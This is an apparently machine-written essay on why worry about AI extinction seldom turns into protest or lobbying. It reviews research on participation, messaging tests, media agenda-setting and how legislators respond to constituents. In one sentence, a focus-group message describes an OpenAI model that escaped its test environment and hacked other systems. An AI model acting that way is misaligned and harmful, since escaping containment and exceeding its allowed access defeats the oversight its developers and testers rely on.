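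Most people who support a movement don't act, even when they see a threat to human survival, as with nuclear weapons. In 1983 about half a million people protested in The Hague against plans to station American nuclear missiles in the Netherlands. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed residents of one Dutch community before and after the demonstration (published in 1987). About three-quarters of residents agreed with the protest's aims. Campaigners had reached about 60% of residents with an appeal to take part, about 10% intended to go, and about 4% went. The largest drop was therefore between being asked to take part and intending to go.

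Five out of six people dropped out between hearing the appeal and intending to go, the largest loss at any stage. More publicity would have done little to prevent this, since most people already agreed and knew about the march. Better reminders could have helped only the 10% who intended to go.

The survey was small and covered one place, but it is a useful comparison. The Dutch movement got one marcher for about every 19 people who shared its aims. AI campaigns have got one petition signature for every 1,650 people who say they are very concerned, and signing a petition is much easier than travelling to The Hague. Churches, trade unions and political parties had helped organise the Dutch protest, so many people heard about it from groups they already belonged to. PauseAI is three years old and has had little time to build ties with groups like these.

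### Are the survey answers sincere?

Another possible explanation is that many respondents have no firm belief about AI and extinction. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides between interviews, apparently at random. On one abstract question about the role of government in housing and electric power, the answers looked like those of a small group with fixed opinions and a much larger group who were guessing.

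Converse's evidence comes from other issues, but the AI polls give reasons to suspect something similar. In 2026, agreement that AI threatens humanity ranged from 27% to 73% depending on the question. YouGov's totals were similar in 2023 and 2026, but individuals' opinions may have changed, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly to find out.

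Using chatbots is weak evidence that someone's belief in the danger of AI is shallow, though SmarterArticles treats it as another sign of this. One person who gives up a chatbot does nothing noticeable to slow the companies down, so someone could sincerely expect a catastrophe and still ask a chatbot for help with an email. YouGov found that frequent users of AI were more worried than people who never used it.

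Insincere answers can't account for most of the gap. Even if only the people who said they were "very concerned" in April meant it, the number of worried Americans would fall from about 120 million to about 50 million, which would still leave a very large number of people doing nothing.

### From intention to behaviour

Even people who intend to act often don't. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured what they did. On average, the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. Intentions had less influence when people lacked control over the behaviour or expected others to react to it, and both conditions apply to political protest.

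None of this evidence concerns AI, and much of it comes from health habits such as exercise and smoking. It also covers whether people act on their intentions, while polls on AI measure worry, which people can feel for years without planning to do anything. In a 2016 review, Sheeran and Webb estimated that people carry out about half of their intentions. If that held for AI, then even if everyone who intended to act did so, the number of people acting would only double.

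Still, doubling would be worthwhile, and it may take little effort. During the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, the researchers David Nickerson and Todd Rogers arranged phone calls that asked people when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. The calls raised turnout by about four percentage points among those who answered. A campaign could similarly help supporters choose a time to write to a lawmaker or meet with one.

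### Can one person matter?

Many people may think that nothing they do could affect how AI develops. People also have an incentive to free-ride, because a law that prevented extinction would protect everyone, including those who did nothing to pass it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue goals their members share for this reason.

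A simple calculation shows when the problem arises. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that one person's action changes the outcome, *B* is the value of that change and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose a law would cut a woman's own risk of death by five percentage points, which she values at £100,000, and that writing to her representative costs her £10 worth of time. Considering only herself, she should write if her letter has more than a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive. Few letters do. But if she values the lives of Britain's other 69 million people as highly as her own, *B* rises to £6.9 trillion, and a chance of one in 690 billion is enough.

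Free-riding is a good reason for inaction only if people think mainly of themselves. Voters in national elections don't always think that way, since one ballot almost never decides the result. A sense of powerlessness may therefore be the greater obstacle. A 2008 meta-analysis by the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues found that people were more likely to take part in collective action if they thought their group could succeed. A sense of injustice and of belonging to the group had effects of similar size. The studies covered many kinds of protest but not AI, and AI campaigners have an unusually hard case to make, because they must persuade supporters that a local meeting could help bring about a worldwide agreement.

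### Did campaigners ask for anything clear?

Campaigners have sometimes asked for different things. The February march demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the marchers they came from different organisations and did not agree on everything, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. The marchers' concerns ranged from safety to labour and art. A coalition that wide can recruit more people, but a worried newcomer may not know what it wants them to do.

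The national walkout on 20 October was a partial test of this explanation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* set one date and one demand, quoted Hubinger's estimate and named 18 partner organisations, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and called on Congress to regulate AI. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported that the walkout drew dozens at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, which has a few thousand students.

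A clear request was therefore not enough to bring out most students on that campus, even six weeks after the warnings. Similarly, ControlAI's emails tell supporters exactly what to do, but only about 2% do it. These are two of the few pieces of direct evidence on AI, and both suggest a clear request helps less than campaigners might hope. But neither campaign compared a clear request with a vague one, so the 2% could be a good result.

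### Avoiding thoughts of death

Some people argue that extinction is too frightening to think about, so the public puts it out of mind. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by holding more tightly to their existing beliefs and identities. The evidence for the theory is mostly not about AI, and some of it has not held up. In one well-known experiment, writing about their own death made Americans more hostile to critics of their country, but 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in a project published in 2022 and found no such effect.

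Fear does not generally make people turn away, either. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies, mostly on health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. They found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and that the effect was larger when the messages also told people what they could do. Most of the studies dealt with dangers that, unlike extinction, individuals can reduce for themselves, for example by having a medical test.

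Avoidance also fits poorly with what happened in September, when PauseAI UK's biggest-ever rush of recruits coincided with a frightening estimate from inside the industry. Some people may well avoid the subject, but there is little reason to think this explains most inaction.

### Underestimating how many others care

People may also hold back because they think they are in a minority. The best evidence comes from research on climate change. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in 2024 by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues, 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. On average, people estimated that only 43% of their compatriots would, and they underestimated the share in every country.

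The 69% may be too high, because respondents only had to answer a survey question. But in a separate American experiment, Andre and his colleagues let participants divide real money between themselves and a climate charity, and those who had learned how many other Americans tried to fight climate change gave more. Correcting the mistake can change behaviour as well as opinions, at least when acting takes only a few seconds.

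Learning that many others plan to protest may make people less likely to join them. Before a march for democracy in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, presumably because they thought their own attendance mattered less. Publicising polls that show widespread worry about AI could reassure people that they are not alone, or persuade them that others will act. No study has yet shown which effect would be stronger.

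### Would a small minority be enough?

Campaigners can reply that they don't need most worried people to act. Politicians hear from few constituents on most issues, so a small number can stand out. In an experiment published by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole in 2015, constituents called randomly chosen Michigan legislators to urge support for an anti-bullying bill. The calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Protests can also influence politics. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained during the first national rallies, in 2009, of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, with places where it stayed dry. Dry weather brought larger crowds and later led to more Republican votes and more conservative voting by members of Congress.

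Both results are encouraging for a movement with more supporters than marchers. But few companies stood to lose money from an anti-bullying bill, while a halt to advanced AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. A rally of 1,000 is also not yet comparable to the Tea Party rallies, which drew hundreds of thousands of people and had one of the two main parties on their side.

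Activists often cite a specific target, the "3.5% rule", which Extinction Rebellion made one of its founding principles. The rule comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth found that none of these campaigns failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at their peak.

That finding comes from campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, often under dictatorships, so it tells us little about how to get a law through an elected parliament. Chenoweth counted people who took part at the height of a campaign, so people who only express agreement in a poll do not count towards the 3.5%. Few campaigns have grown that large, and those that did may already have had enough public support and organisation to succeed anyway. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth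 called the figure a rule of thumb and noted that an uprising in Bahrain had failed even though more than 6% of the population took part.

Chenoweth found that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5% of the population. This is fortunate for AI campaigners, because 3.5% of Britain's population is about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the turnout at PauseAI's largest rally. Even a huge crowd can fail in a democracy. In February 2003, at least 750,000 people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion a month later.

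For a campaign that wants legislation, the number of constituents who contact each lawmaker is a more useful target. Sending fifty letters to each of Britain's 650 members of parliament would take 32,500 people writing one letter each, fewer than one in a thousand people in the country. But only 2% of ControlAI's supporters respond to a request. At that rate, the campaign would need about 1.6 million people on its mailing list, or about 160,000 if it concentrated on 65 members whose votes were in doubt.

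## Do warnings of extinction move people less than warnings about jobs and children?

Warnings of extinction probably do move most of the public less than warnings about jobs and children. When researchers asked Americans which messages about AI would make them act, those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. Extinction also came last in a British trial. But these tests mostly measured what people said would move them, and PauseAI's biggest surge of recruits, in September 2026, followed a warning that AI might kill everyone. Campaigners also disagree about whether people who join over jobs or children would go on to support policies against extinction.

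### The American message test

The best-known case for talking about nearer harms comes from professional campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to produce a mass movement. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them have a professional interest in the idea that better messages can mobilise the public. But they worry about extinction themselves and say that early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

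In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 random sets of four. In each set, people picked the most and the least compelling message, judged by how likely it was to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

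(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If a message appears 1,000 times, and people choose it as the most compelling 300 times and as the least compelling 200 times, it scores 0.1.

| Theme | Result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores | Stronger among women and older people |
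| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Stronger among Trump voters and the oldest |
| Inequality | More often least compelling than most | Stronger among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often least compelling than most | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk was the lowest or second-lowest performing theme in most groups, but not among the youngest adults. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, exaggerates in calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

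The test recorded only stated reactions, since nobody had to sign or send anything. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores rank the six themes against each other but don't show whether any of them would move people to protest. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore also raise concern without leading to action.

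Warnings of extinction can still have an effect even when they rank last. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 100 people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The study was small and relied on people's own reports of how they had changed.

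Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another comparison of stories about AI, in which the most compelling one described a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. A future catastrophe can apparently hold people's attention if the story has a person in it.

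Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their own experience, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Avoidance of death fits their results poorly, because warnings about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and still scored better than warnings about extinction. Lack of experience may matter more, although hardly any Americans have lived through an attack with such weapons either.

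They also looked at Google searches, a minimal form of action. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. This supports the case for talking about children, but one news story isn't enough to separate the effect of the theme from the effect of heavy coverage.

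### Who might act

The paper also covers which members of the public campaigners should approach. It uses a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between the two opposing statements in each of 15 pairs, and the researchers used a statistical model to sort them by attitude into 20 groups. They recommend that campaigners approach two groups in particular.

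The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI heavily and join protests more often than average. They are twice as likely as other respondents to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are richer, slightly older and more progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

These groups could help a campaign decide where to advertise. But the researchers picked them partly because they were already politically active, and tested the messages in a separate survey of Americans, so the paper doesn't show that talking about jobs would make either group do more. Among the World Guardians, 57% worried about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% about AI making decisions in politics, which are both closer to worries about losing control of AI than about losing a job.

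### Tests that compare separate groups

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, proposed a stronger test in a funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group planned to show different people different harms, then measure both their intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. In March 2026 it ran a trial of this kind with 3,467 British adults and 11 harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

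The index compares harms with each other, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total covers the whole trial and doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures. Still, two groups using different methods in different countries both found that extinction ranked last, which makes the result more believable than either test alone.

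The two tests had different results for jobs, which ranked first in America but well behind environmental damage in Britain. People tend to mention job loss first when nobody prompts them, so the most common worry may not be the most persuasive reason to act. In the British trial, anger predicted willingness to act, but anxiety did not. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because people find the danger easier to believe when they can picture how it would happen.

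People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that advertised local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users. People had said gentle messages would motivate them, but urgent ones worked better. In other climate experiments, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely promote, did not change what they did.

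The largest study to compare easy and effortful responses to alarming messages is also about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions in 63 countries. The dataset includes 59,508 eligible participants, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. One intervention used frightening information to provoke negative emotions. In another, participants wrote a letter to someone in a future generation, and in a third, they thought about how climate change would affect their own lives.

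The frightening message increased willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1%. Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3%, after the exercise that made the danger feel closer. The researchers then gave participants a dull task, checking rows of numbers, and had a tree planted for each page completed. None of the interventions led people to do more of the task, and several led them to do less, perhaps because the interventions had already used up some of their patience.

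A campaign that counts shares could therefore think a frightening video had succeeded when it had led to no further effort. But the study doesn't favour personal appeals either, because the exercise that made climate change feel close and personal also failed to get more trees planted. The study is only a rough guide to AI, because checking numbers is very different from joining a protest and most people already know about climate change.

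### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Another objection to extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

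On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise could be chance. The only result that supported the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

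In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told his university, the University of Zurich, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" (*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

The experiments give good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers dismiss other harms. They give little evidence about the effect of months of coverage, and none about whether newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, would neglect one problem to deal with the other. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusions also concern beliefs rather than action. They looked at whether extinction stories weaken concern about present harms, but campaigners who begin with present harms need to know whether stories about those harms lead people to worry about extinction.

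### What data centres show about local harms

Data centres are the clearest case of a nearby harm from AI becoming an election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters said data centres were a major factor, although other issues mattered more. Large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed having one built in their community.

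It is less clear how many votes this changed. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition had helped Democratic candidates. But many of those people would have voted Democratic anyway, and most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Voters' own accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence, as was the American message test, though these people had actually voted.

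*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, contrasts the 300 people at the London march in February with the hundreds of thousands who, by the essay's count, are organising against local data centres in 49 American states. PauseAI has since drawn larger crowds, but they are still far smaller than the opposition to data centres.

The message is only one reason for this. A local authority can reject a data centre, so a few hundred neighbours can visibly win, whereas no council can stop superintelligence. Residents also face the noise and the electricity bills. AI campaigners could likewise choose goals that supporters have some chance of achieving, whichever harm they talk about. But a company that loses in one county can build in another, so local victories do little to prevent extinction unless they add up to a limit on computing power.

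### Would people who join over jobs come to care about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms people already recognise and then connect them to wider reforms. They model this on environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. They suggest that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to laws requiring safety testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Such laws would also cover far more dangerous systems. They admit that governments might instead stop at parental controls and age limits. The entrepreneur's essay also says it is unproven that addressing narrow harms would lead to rules for the most advanced AI.

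An organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI once held a similar view, expecting recruits to come round to extinction in time, as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser changed their mind after PauseAI got the leaders of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, and nobody responded. Media campaigns on copyright also got little attention. The organiser now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does, including protests about narrower issues. When the group protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments, it used its signs and speeches to present extinction as a major reason to care.

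This shows that recruiting through nearer harms can be hard, but it is weak evidence about whether such recruits later change their minds, because there were hardly any. The organiser couldn't explain the failure. Artists who wanted payment for their work may have thought a group that wanted to pause AI had little to offer them. A campaign about children or jobs, run by people known for those issues, might have done better.

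One reader of the entrepreneur's essay thought the danger of extinction was "massively overblown" and would refuse to join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about AI's visible effects. A campaign that began with present harms would therefore gain this reader as a member, but one who thinks the arguments about that danger are wrong and might oppose a costly law to prevent extinction.

People's reasons for worrying about AI matter more for some laws than for others. People worried about chatbots and children and people worried about extinction both have good reason to support independent testing, so they can work together without agreeing about the future. But the international ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants would do nothing for a teenager using today's chatbots, and a parent could reasonably be satisfied with an age limit and stop campaigning.

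A single message could also cover both kinds of harm. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all of them. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. The OpenAI incident gives listeners a real event that connects familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. But the groups were reacting to a case for safety guardrails, which are much easier to support than a halt.

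### Different audiences

The message that works best on the average person may not be the best for recruiting activists. In an invented example, 100,000 people hear a warning about jobs, and 3,000 sign a petition and 20 become regular volunteers. Another 100,000 hear a warning about extinction, and 1,000 sign and 60 volunteer. A test that reports average reactions would favour the warning about jobs, even if the campaign badly needed volunteers. Neither the American nor the British test followed people long enough to find out who became an activist.

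PauseAI's September surge shows that a warning of extinction can recruit people when it comes from inside the industry and leads the news. Nobody knows whether a campaign about jobs would have recruited more or fewer people if the same researchers had resigned over unemployment.

Lawmakers may also react differently from the public, since some have signed statements that name extinction. In a private briefing they can ask questions and raise doubts, which people taking an online survey can't do. A campaign could talk to lawmakers about extinction and to voters about children. But lawmakers would then hear from constituents who wanted safer chatbots, and could satisfy them without addressing superintelligence.

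## How do the press and public figures carry concern from the public to politicians?

News coverage gets people talking about an issue, and lawmakers sometimes change their votes after hearing from a few constituents. Randomised experiments support both claims. But the experiments with lawmakers dealt with fairly minor bills in American states, and none followed an issue from a news story to a vote. Campaigners on AI have shown they can get journalists to write about extinction, but they have much less evidence that politicians acted because of the coverage.

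### How coverage makes an issue seem important

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Researchers call this influence agenda-setting. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published in 1972, was the founding study.

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much coverage those problems got in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied most of the town's political news. The correlation between the voters' emphasis on each problem and the media's was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor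 ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare only five main issues in one town. Voters and editors could also have been reacting separately to the same events. McCombs and Shaw admitted that they had not proved causation, but they thought separate reactions were an unlikely explanation, since few voters could observe national politics except through the media. That is a fair point about a campaign, but voters with sons in Vietnam knew about the war from their own families. Better evidence came in the 1980s, when Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited television newscasts and showed them to volunteers over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem came to rate it as more important for the country.

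Agenda-setting should be strong for extinction from AI, which nobody has experienced directly. But until recently the press gave more attention to other harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an OpenAI model to identify the harms described in about 16,000 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risk. Coverage like that could make readers think AI is an important issue without making them think of extinction.

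Coverage is also better at informing people than at changing their opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,000 participants. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw true or false news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. This had a large effect on people's factual beliefs and almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments compared two versions of the news, so they don't show what happens when people hear about a danger for the first time. Still, a reader could plausibly learn that some scientists fear extinction without becoming more supportive of a ban.

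### An experiment with real newsrooms

Editors publish what they expect readers to care about, so it is hard to tell whether coverage causes public interest or follows it. In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White solved this problem by persuading journalists to publish their articles at randomly chosen times. The experiment required nearly five years of negotiation with news outlets.

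In each trial, two to five outlets, most of them small, prepared articles on the same subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly picked one of them for the outlets to run the articles. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. After 35 trials, the researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in weeks with and without the articles.

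The articles increased discussion by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts. The paper's headline figure, an increase of 62.7%, compares a whole week of extra posts with the normal number for a single day. Compared with a normal week, the increase was 10.4%. Even so, each trial added only about 2.94 articles:

13,166 ÷ 2.94 ≈ 4,480 extra posts per article

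The articles drew a large response for pieces in small publications. Many of the posts came from people who would not otherwise have joined in, and the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the views in the articles.

The experiment by King and colleagues is good evidence that a few articles can start a public conversation and that the conversation soon ends. It does not show whether the articles affected policy, because the researchers measured what people posted, not what lawmakers did. The trials also took place in quiet weeks and excluded breaking news, while most coverage of AI extinction has followed sudden events.

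Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019) compared tweets by members of Congress with tweets by the public. They found that members more often followed changes in what the public was discussing than led them, and paid most attention to their own party's supporters. This finding is based on which group took up a topic first, so both may have been responding to something else.

Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) have stronger evidence that coverage can change a government decision. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympics or other big news. The Olympics don't affect when disasters happen, so the most likely explanation is that less coverage led to less aid. But disaster relief is cheap, officials can approve it quickly, and no industry lobbies against it, none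 of which is true of a law that stops AI companies from building their most valuable products.

### Opinion leaders and party leaders

People also get their opinions from each other. In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, and found that campaign coverage converted very few of them. Voters mentioned conversations more often than newspapers or radio. The researchers suggested that ideas travel in two steps, first from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow the news closely, and then from them to their friends, relatives and colleagues.

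Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea of a two-step flow in *Personal Influence* (1955). They asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, whether they had recently changed their minds about household goods, fashion, films or public affairs, and who had influenced them. They then tried to interview those people too. They found opinion leaders at every level of society, but people whom others consulted about films often had no influence on politics.

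Katz and Lazarsfeld's theory of opinion leaders did less well on public affairs, the subject that matters most here. The women they studied remembered no personal contact for 58% of their changes of opinion on public affairs. Campaigners also apply the idea loosely to newspaper columnists and YouTubers, who speak to strangers, whereas the opinion leaders in the theory were mostly people their followers knew. Persuading a columnist is therefore more like getting good coverage than like persuading someone's friend or relative.

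John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives politicians a larger role in shaping public opinion. In Zaller's model, whether people receive a message depends on how closely they follow politics. Those who receive it then accept or reject it, often according to which side it comes from. They answer polls from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first. If leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share their view, but if leaders disagree, those people divide along party lines. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War, where an early consensus among leaders broke down.

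Public concern about climate change fits this model well. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys of Americans' concern from 2002 to 2010. Concern depended most on signals from politicians in the two parties and on the state of the economy. News coverage also affected concern, but the coverage itself largely followed the politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no measurable effect. Carmichael and Brulle (2017) extended the analysis to 2013 and again found that political leaders and the media played an important role.

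In these studies, much of the concern passed from politicians to the public, which is awkward for campaigners who expect the press to carry it from the public to politicians. The studies are observational, and politicians may have been responding to voters. But by September 2026, opinion on AI was starting to show a similar pattern, with liberals more worried about extinction than conservatives. If Zaller is right, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely, and more coverage of a partisan argument would widen it.

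Experiments confirm that politicians can change voters' minds. In Broockman and Butler's study, *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, state legislators sent some constituents letters stating a position the constituents disagreed with. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the American education campaign group 50CAN, reports that the study questioned 1,047 constituents before and after the letters, in what they believed was an unrelated survey. The letters moved opinion towards the legislator's position, and long explanations worked no better than short ones.

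A lawmaker who publicly backs rules on superintelligence could win over some voters without explaining much, because those voters trust the lawmaker. But these voters might not know which weaker rules would fail to prevent extinction.

Who delivers a message can matter as much as its content. After Congress passed Barack Obama's health reform, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct a false rumour that it would create "death panels". 50CAN reports that support for the reform was 51% among people who hadn't read the rumour and 42% among those who had. A correction from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform, raised support to 48%. With a correction from a Democrat, support was 37%. The experiment had 1,597 participants in five groups, so small differences could be chance, but the 11-point gap between the two corrections probably isn't. Berinsky concluded that people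 believe politicians more when they speak against their own interests. The insiders who warned of extinction in September 2026 had a similar advantage, since they were criticising the industry in which they had built their careers.

### Do politicians know what voters think?

Public concern can't put pressure on politicians who don't know about it, and politicians are often wrong about what their voters think. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) uses 3,765 surveys completed in 2012 and 2014 by American politicians, most of them state legislators or candidates. It compares the politicians' estimates of support for particular policies in their districts with estimates from a large national survey. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. Even in districts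 where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one.

Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates of their constituents' views, but the estimates were too conservative overall. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes from which constituents contact their politicians. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives, and they were especially likely to do so if the member was also a Republican.

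According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, later research instead found that political elites tend to assume the public agrees with them, a mistake psychologists call the false consensus effect. It found less support for a general tendency to overestimate how conservative the public is.

The two explanations suggest different tactics for AI campaigners. If politicians judge opinion by who contacts them, a small organised group on either side can make its cause look more popular than it is. Residents who write in to complain about data centres could also convince a lawmaker that people worry about AI mostly because of electricity bills. But if politicians project their own views onto voters, one who finds extinction far-fetched will assume that voters do too. Private briefings such as ControlAI's might then change the politician's view of both the danger and public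 opinion. Nobody has published a study of how accurately lawmakers judge their constituents' views on extinction from AI.

### Do they change their votes when someone tells them?

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met to vote on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. According to 50CAN, the correlation between constituents' support and the legislator's vote was nearly zero among legislators who didn't get the results.

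This result is encouraging for democracy, but it helps a campaign only where voters support the campaign's aims. Sharing local polls on AI with politicians would probably strengthen the case for independent safety standards, which are popular, and could weaken the case for a halt, which is much less popular.

Polls can inform politicians only if they read the results. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at accurate data on what their constituents thought. Only 11% looked in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second, according to PoliSciData, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

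The most likely reason for the difference is that New Mexico's legislators received a single result about a bill they were about to vote on, and didn't have to search an online dashboard for it. The researchers there had also worked with a newspaper, and politicians may take a poll more seriously if they expect voters to read about it. A campaign with a local poll on AI should probably wait for a relevant bill and give the results to a journalist as well as to the lawmaker.

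### What a few calls or emails can do

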